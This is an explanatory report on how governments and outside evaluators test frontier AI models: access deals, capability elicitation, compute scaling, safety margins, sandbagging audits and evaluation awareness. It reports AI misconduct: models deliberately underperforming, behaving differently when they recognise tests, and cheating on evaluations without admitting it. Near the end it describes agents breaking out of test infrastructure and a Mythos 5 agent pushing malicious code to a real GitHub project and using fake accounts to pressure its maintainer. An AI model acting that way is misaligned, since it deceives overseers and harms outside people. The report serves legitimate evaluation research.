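Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The company said the model was at first available only to organisations based in the United States, the Greek site Reporter.gr reported in *ΗΠΑ*. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to this model but still had pre-release access to other advanced systems.

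The White House reversed its request in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which relayed a report in The Telegraph. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it has since had access to at least one new OpenAI model, with the safeguards disabled, for capability testing. The results don't show whether AISI also received the release safeguards, their design details and time to test repairs, as it did in 2025, or whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1.

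Even with goodwill on both sides, it matters who tests first. If American agencies take the full 30 days and AISI has to wait for them, AISI gets only the time left before launch. In 2024 the two institutes tested the same models jointly, so neither had to wait for the other. AISI also can't count on the new arrangement lasting, because the US government used export controls in June to keep Anthropic's latest models from foreigners.

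### Embedded assessors

While the governments argued over access, developers gave some private evaluators much more of it. An embedded assessor works inside the company, uses its equipment and can read many of its internal documents. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent by giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

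Under political pressure, the industry then came close to promising such access. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, unlike the June order, addresses safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord commits the companies to having an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work, but creates no new regulatory requirements.

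Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the main terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November. The most detailed terms for OpenAI's scheme are those of Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report them.

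| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Staff | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the restricted categories | OpenAI selects who may talk, and Apollo can suggest names |
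| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on the use of conversations |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Right to object | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the assessor, because a reviewer who can choose whom to talk to can follow up a surprise, while one working from a list of agreed claims mostly learns about those claims. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

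Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme and its choice of assessors but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise.

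It is still an improvement on OpenAI's pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported making, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

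In both schemes, the company chooses its own assessors, which weakens their independence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR's embedded team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These rules address financial ties and leaks, but assessors who want to be invited back still have a reason to be lenient.

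For the safeguards that this kind of government testing examines, the limited scope of OpenAI's first assessments is a bigger problem than any lack of independence. The assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none is mainly about whether a member of the public can get harmful help. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developer, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

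The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which is much closer to that question. But SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. It needs the company's approval to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also notes, although Anthropic may extend its rights after this review.

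### What only governments can bring

Private evaluators can't completely replace government testers, because governments know things about attackers that nobody else does. Anthropic credits CAISI and AISI with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling. This knowledge is most useful for the parts of a risk estimate that a jailbreak test doesn't measure. A private red team can count how many answers got past the safeguards, but an agency that follows real weapons programmes is better placed to judge whether those answers would have helped anyone, and how many people are trying.

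Labour is harder for governments to supply, even for AISI, which has about £66 million a year according to Reporter.gr. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards in 2025, about three years of work for one person. To match that effort for ten releases a year, a government would need about 30 full-time red-teamers for biology alone. Governments would do better to leave routine attacks to contractors and to bug bounties, which pay members of the public for the flaws they report, so that government testers could concentrate on threats that require secret knowledge.

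When testers rely on confidential information, their results tend to stay confidential too, which is a serious problem when other people have to judge the risk. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing a record of their access even when they withhold their findings. The record would list the model version they tested, the safeguards that were on, the hours and queries they used, whether bans applied and which fixes they checked. METR's early 2026 report opens with a similar disclosure, stating that METR redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. A record like this seems unlikely to help an attacker.

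All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse. In September, a government initiated the refusal. Whoever estimates the risk can still discourage refusal by treating missing access as uncertainty. If a developer won't let anyone test its release safeguards, a cautious estimate would assume that attackers can get every answer the pre-mitigation model can give, which in the invented example means all 70 instead of 30. That would often overstate the risk, but the developer could correct the estimate by allowing the test.

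## Measuring what the model can do without safeguards

In the invented example, the 70 usable answers from the pre-mitigation model are an upper limit on what an attacker can get only if the testers elicited the model's capability well. If a better team could have got 90, an attacker who gets past the safeguards might too, and even the cautious assumption that every safeguard fails would understate the risk.

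A developer that underestimates its model, believing it can answer only five of the 100 questions, also has little reason to build strong safeguards, and testers have little reason to attack them.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, misread the instructions, lacked a tool or run out of time. Success demonstrates the skill directly, so it is much stronger evidence than failure, and testers usually treat a score as a lower bound on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it explains how testers elicited the capability.

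Cheating can make a score too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how the model got its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Test tasks are also tidier than real crimes. METR has found that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. A score obtained without cheating is therefore a lower bound only on how well the model could do the test tasks.

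### Elicitation step by step

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist AISI wrote to make its teams' experiments more rigorous and easier to compare.

Testers first need to remove refusals, usually by getting a suitable version of the model from the developer. They should still count the refusals that remain. If the model gives 70 usable answers and refuses 15 other questions, the number it can answer could be anywhere from 70 to 85.

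They then measure a baseline with a plain set-up so that they can tell how much the later work adds. They also decide what they will compare with the baseline, and they run a small pilot.

Testers next build a scaffold around the model. They can give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access, and write prompts that encourage it to plan. They can also have it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. Much of the benefit comes from fixing simple failures, such as a model repeatedly sending the right command in the wrong format. AISI treats part of this work as a craft and has a working group to teach it.

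Testers should do all this tuning on a separate set of development tasks. If they try 50 scaffolds on the final test and keep the best one, they will partly be selecting for luck. This inflates the score, whereas most elicitation mistakes lower it.

Once the scaffold is settled, the testers raise the computing budget until more computing stops helping or they run out of money. They also repeat every task, because a model's results vary between attempts. AISI normally makes ten attempts per task. Ten attempts can still miss something that a real attacker could achieve by continuing to try. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

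Finally, they report the uncertainty. AISI calculates a success rate for each task and derives the standard error from the spread between tasks. Suppose the model in the example always gets the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong. The standard error is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. This interval accounts for chance in which questions the testers wrote but not for bad elicitation, so the score can be far too low even if the interval is narrow.

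It is hard to know when to stop testing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, suggest continuing until testers see no more spurious failures, further effort brings diminishing returns and, ideally, no known technique would predictably produce a large improvement. They would accept less effort when the attacker in the threat model is unsophisticated, which seems right unless someone more skilled shares tools with that attacker. Under AISI's protocol, researchers also report approaches that failed, which saves their colleagues time and gives readers some evidence that the testers had run out of ideas.

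AISI does not always meet this standard itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples), does not use the maximum computing budget and does not always build a scaffold for the task at hand. It concludes that it may be underestimating the models' maximum capabilities.

### How much scaffolds add

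According to the same report, AISI spent just two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for hacking tasks. It changed the model's standing instructions, its command-line tool and the way it organised long pieces of work. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points over AISI's previous best scaffold. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure computing effort.

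AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. An attacker using it could therefore reach the same success rate for about an eighth of the money.

It is unclear whether AISI measured the 10-point gain on the same tasks it had tuned on. The report's text says the gain was on the development set, while a caption says that AISI tuned on a separate development set. If the tasks were the same, some of the gain is luck.

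On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap had narrowed by the time of AISI's report, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether the companies' own programming products would outperform its general-purpose scaffolds. It compared them by 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a very simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Both products are designed for a person to check in now and then, but METR's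 tests had no such person.

These results are compatible with AISI's. A competent general scaffold seems to achieve most of the performance that another general scaffold would, but work aimed at one kind of task can still improve results. This is a problem for testers of hacking or biology, since a scaffold that is good enough for ordinary programming may miss much of what a model can do in those areas.

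### How much computing adds

Allowing models more tokens or turns per attempt has recently improved performance more than redesigning the scaffold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports a study with the security company Irregular. The two organisations ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than normal. All the models improved, and the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

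The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds eight points, adding another eight would take a total budget of about 250 million.

Attempts under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A tester who runs 100 tasks ten times each would pay about $10,000, but an attacker with one target pays only for attempts on that target. The developer's requirement specifies an attacker with $1,000, who could afford about 100 attempts. A test that stops at 2 million tokens therefore represents an attacker with much less money than the developer specified.

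Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for small budgets because short attempts rarely work. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what a profit-minded criminal would spend, but it greatly underestimates what someone determined to get into one particular hospital would spend.

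*More compute, more capability*, a second and broader study that AISI published in mid-2026, treats capability as a curve that rises with the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the study treats the score as a lower bound. On hacking tasks, the newest models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AI also appears to progress faster when the budget is larger. For models released over the previous year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

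*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. All the models used the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit more than one answer per attempt. The table shows the average gain from raising the compute budget above the level typical of published evaluations.

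| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

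The software figures look small because evaluators already use large token budgets for those benchmarks. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because it is based on 12 problems.

Feedback also affected the results. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Testers should give the model feedback similar to what a real attacker would get. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so a hacking test should tell the model too. Someone attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure may wait much longer and learn less from a failure, so a test with instant feedback would exaggerate how much the model helps that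 person.

A flat curve can also mislead testers into concluding that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, longer attempts hardly helped, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget across ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Ten answers are much less useful, though, to a user who can't tell which one is good.

METR (2026) suggested in July that a raw score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that a metric has to take spending into account when it raises the score a lot. The AI researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that companies' safety frameworks should assume realistic high-compute use.

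Runs with high token budgets are expensive, so AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve that earlier models could not, and people making safety decisions most need to know about those tasks.

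### What testers cannot elicit before release

After release, users build new scaffolds, connect new tools, fine-tune the model where they can and combine it with others.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they asked how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing *C* and then enhanced does as well as an unenhanced model trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques they studied, and more than twentyfold for some. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

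They ran no experiments and took their figures from papers whose authors may have picked flattering benchmarks. One of their estimates was 1,200,000, and they accepted that some looked implausibly high. Their list is also out of date as a guide to what testers miss, because it includes techniques that developers and testers now use routinely, such as asking a model to think step by step and letting it use a web browser. AISI's protocol still cited the range of five to twenty in 2025, but that range mostly describes gains that a competent test would already include.

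Newer estimates suggest that spending, rather than scaffolds, is now the largest source of gains after release, although the tasks and measures differ. In AISI's hacking tests, using twenty times as many tokens multiplied the time horizon by about seven. Gains from spending also need no new ideas. Token prices keep falling, so an attempt that only a rich attacker can afford at release may be cheap a year later.

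Fine-tuning is harder to allow for. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government might train a model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and testers without that collection cannot replicate the training. Fine-tuning can also restore dangerous knowledge that a developer deliberately kept out of a model. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

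Combining models can also spread a capability beyond the system testers examined. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers used a safeguarded frontier model to improve weaker open models, which closed 25% to 39% of their performance gap with the frontier model on chemical weapons tasks.

Users may also find methods that testers miss, because they far outnumber any test team. Suppose 100,000 users experiment seriously with a model, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of finding a much better way to use it. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that person may post the method online. In November 2024, AISI tried to gain some of this advantage by offering a bounty for new scaffolds.

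### Setting a safety margin

Testers can allow for these gains, which they can't measure, by leaving a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which a developer introduces protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous.

A much weaker model than the one in the example might give six usable answers out of 100, where the developer has decided that 20 would be dangerous. The testers add five points for sampling error and ten for better scaffolds, the gain AISI got in two weeks. The total is 21, so the developer cannot rule out danger. If the testers then spend two weeks improving the scaffold themselves and the score rises only to eight, they still add five points for sampling error but only five for later improvements. The total is now 18, so the model passes.

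The second total is lower because the testers replaced a guess with a measurement. A weak model may gain much less from a good scaffold than a strong one does, and testers can't know how much until they try it. They should use the margin only for things they can't test.

The slope of the capability curve is useful evidence for the size of a margin. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

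*g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2*

This gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, *g* is about 10 points, so the testers might expect about 53% at 500 million. They could use those 10 points as the margin if they think attackers will be able to afford ten times as many tokens before the next test. McFadyen and colleagues count growth below one point per tenfold increase as weak. All ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were growing faster than that at 50 million tokens, so a margin for spending is hard to avoid on those tasks.

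Testers can also estimate how much a new model's results might improve after release by taking a model that has been public for a year and comparing its score before release with the best result anyone has got from it since. This is probably the most direct evidence available, but it assumes that the next year will resemble the last one.

In late 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or other models OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI research tenfold or sustain themselves independently of humans. It did not assess misuse. Its best estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

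METR then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, and projected each forward. It also allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the best estimate. METR thought most reasonable versions of the method would give estimates under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either danger.

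METR also checked for ways the starting figure could be wrong. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the figure to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither changed the conclusion. For some of the other risks, METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance. METR did not verify this statement.

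The margin was generous, but it may not have stayed that way for long. By mid-2026, AISI's estimate for the newest models on hacking tasks was 14 hours at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. AISI used different tasks and included models from other companies, and METR had warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend. Still, a margin that covers six months should not be relied on after that period ends.

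A margin can also be too large. With a threshold of 20 answers and a margin of 20 points, even a model that answers nothing fails, so every model looks dangerous and the test no longer helps a developer decide where to put its best safeguards. People will also learn to ignore the test. The remedy is to justify each part of the margin separately, so that a critic can dispute the ten points for scaffolds without disputing the idea of a margin.

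Developers rarely let outsiders check how they account for enhancements made after training. Google DeepMind's framework mentions a safety buffer and allows for adjusting it, but Stelling and colleagues scored the framework only 25% on explaining how it accounts for these enhancements. They wanted to know which enhancements and forecasts the company had used to check that the buffer was wide enough.

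### When inability settles the matter

If a model can't do the harmful task, even allowing for a suitable margin, the developer does not need to show that its safeguards work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this argument from inability as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to.

Goemans and colleagues applied this argument to hacking. The developer starts with the easiest ways the model could contribute to unacceptable harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. For example, an amateur with some technical knowledge might use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help in these cases, it probably can't help in harder ones.

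The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for real attacks, such as exercises that require exploiting a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. It sets the threshold at the score of a more skilled attacker, for example someone starting a career in security, and claims that the amateur with the model stays below that person's level. To support this claim, the developer needs the test results, evidence that the tasks predict real ability, and evidence that the testers properly drew out the model's abilities and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

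The strength of the argument depends on the choice of tasks. A company that wants to launch has a reason to pick tasks its model fails, so outsiders should check the selection. Adding up scores on separate skills can miss what the model achieves when it combines them. The developer also can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for these after release and taking the model offline if necessary. That won't work for an open-weight model, so its developer needs a larger margin or more foresight.

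A capability test can be enough to show that a model is below the threshold when the score plus the margin is below it, more tokens and better scaffolds no longer raise the score, and the test tasks are easier than the real ones. If the score alone is above the threshold, the safety argument must rely on safeguards. In other cases, the developer can either test more or assume that the model is capable.

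The best current models are well past this point for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, so nobody can plausibly argue that it is unable to attack a poorly defended company. Models have been moving towards the same point in biology. By the end of 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested was better than human experts at answering questions about failed laboratory experiments. Trials with human participants are needed to find out whether that lets a novice finish the work, but a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help.

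Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability still matters for smaller models and for individual threats. A developer might show that its model can't help a state laboratory that already employs experts, while accepting that the model could help an amateur. The developer would then need safeguards only against amateurs.

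## Checking whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use

If a model has a dangerous ability but holds it back during a test, the developer can't use the result to argue that the model lacks that ability. A model that recognises a test may also refuse requests it would answer for a customer, and a model that finds the answer key may pass a test it would otherwise fail. In the invented example, these problems could distort both counts of usable answers: the 70 from the pre-mitigation model and the 30 that attackers obtained despite the safeguards.

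| Problem | Measured capability | Measured strength of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Too low | Too high, if the model also gives the red team deliberately poor answers |
| Evaluation awareness (the model can tell it is being tested) | Too low if the model holds back, otherwise unaffected | Too high if the model refuses more under test, too low if it treats the test as a harmless exercise |
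| Cheating on test tasks | Too high | Too high if cheating inflates only the 70, too low if it inflates only the 30 |

To illustrate the last row, suppose ten of the 70 answers came from an answer key that no real attacker would have. The model could then supply only 60 without the key. The 30 answers the attackers got would be half of that, not 43%, so the safeguards were weaker than they looked.

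### Evidence of sandbagging

A model might underperform strategically, to avoid restrictions on its use, or by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model to stop refusing may remove only the open refusals and leave hidden underperformance behind. A developer could easily make this mistake while preparing a pre-mitigation model for testers. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail the tests.

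Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when instructed to. AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can do this subtly. By December 2025, researchers had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted in an evaluation. AISI had run an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about intending to underperform.

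If one transcript in 900 had contained such reasoning, AISI would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none in 2,700, assuming the monitor never missed a case. Stated intent to underperform was therefore rare, but a model could underperform without stating that it meant to. This caveat is more important because AISI found, in its 2026 work on cheating, that models often break the rules without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

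### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, of AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested detection methods on models whose true abilities they knew. Their red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the researchers prove that these two models still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but two of them had odd, harmless behaviours that might cause false alarms.

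A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed. The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the instructions and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three normal models was sandbagging, and it described one of the two real sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed". One of the normal models was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted baseline, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found the copy's ordinary weakness suspicious. After the second phase, it had classified two of the five correctly.

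The researchers compared ten methods. They tested three of these (sandbagging probes, fuzzing and sparse autoencoders) only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
| Varying the instructions | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Did not separate sandbaggers from innocent models |
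| Deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagger, but also reacted to harmless habits |
| Sandbagging probes, which look for underperformance directly | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing, which adds noise to internal activity | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into separate features | Found some suspicious features, but might not have changed the outcome |
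| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but also improved some innocent models |
| Training on a different test | Worked on the broad sandbagger but not the selective one |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement in the sandbaggers |

Training on a single correct answer was the best method, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks, where the second sandbagger was underperforming. The researchers later found that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the trigger. The same training raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging by ten points on other tests. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and its size isn't a measure of how much the model was underperforming.

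This matters less for estimating residual risk than for deciding whether a model is trustworthy. An innocent model that gains ten points from one example was probably under-elicited, and an attacker able to train it could get the same gain, so testers can use the higher score. But they need varied tasks. In the game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in its one example.

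This method requires permission to fine-tune the model, which AISI often lacks, and a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for tasks beyond any human expert. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and the method may work less well on a model that sandbags strategically without such training. That model might resist the fine-tuning, though it might also be easier to catch because it writes its strategy down. Both sandbagging models in the study came from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. The study had one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, so the researchers could not estimate how often any method would work.

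### Models that recognise a test

In a few of the 2,700 transcripts, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Test environments may contain many clues. In an experiment reported in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

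Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Nexairi Mentis, summarising an AISI case study from April 2026, reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 made such remarks less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. A lower count for a newer model could mean that it recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions fewer of those it recognises. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

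A model behaving differently in tests than in use is a bigger problem for testing refusals than for testing capability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Refusal tests are the second kind. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so whether or not it recognised the test, but a refusal shows only that the model refused in that setting.

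Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't, and it recognises 60% of the testers' requests as tests. The testers will measure a refusal rate of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80%, or 89%. If the model never mistakes a real request for a test, it will comply with 20% of attackers' harmful requests, nearly twice the 11% measured in testing.

A separate classifier is less exposed to this problem. An input classifier gives the same text the same score, whether or not the main model has worked out that it is being tested. If it catches 90% of harmful requests, including 90% of those that the main model would answer, the complete system lets through 1.1% under test and 2% in use. The test still overstates the refusal rate, but by less than one percentage point instead of nine.

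An output classifier needs more careful testing because it reads what the main model writes. When the main model refuses, the classifier has nothing to block, so testers learn little about how well it works. They can avoid this by giving it harmful answers from the pre-mitigation model. Unrealistic test requests can still produce a misleading score for either classifier, but testers can fix that by writing more realistic ones.

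For refusals, testers can compare transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, and use the lower refusal rate. In the example, that would be 80%, or somewhat more if the second group includes tests that the model recognised without saying so.

### Cheating on test tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat. All five models cheated some of the time, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently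 cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in how companies train their models.

CAISI has the same problem. NIST describes several examples from CAISI's tests of agents. In some, existing solutions contaminated the test, and in others, the agent gamed the automatic grader.

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, and testers find that it cheated on 14 of those. Without cheating, it would have scored between 56 and 70, because it might have been able to solve some of the 14 properly. The testers can narrow the range by removing the shortcuts it used and rerunning those 14 tasks.

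Testers can't reliably find cheating just by asking the model. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI uses another AI model to search the transcripts and has staff review them by hand. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. These checks take time, and in the worst case they aren't enough. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

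Testers should keep the runs in which a model cheated, because a failed task can still reveal a dangerous skill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased research model, had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure during cybersecurity tests, gained internet access and reached other companies' systems. They did this to cheat on a test, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). Those runs are alarming evidence of hacking ability, even though they are worthless as test answers.

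AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI published this on 21 July 2026, four days before a more serious case began.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI compared two simulated company networks in a total of 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability.

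One agent, running Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had wrongly concluded the project would give it a way into the simulated network, because a developer's email address used a domain it had already seen inside its sandbox. The agent submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer, who rejected it.

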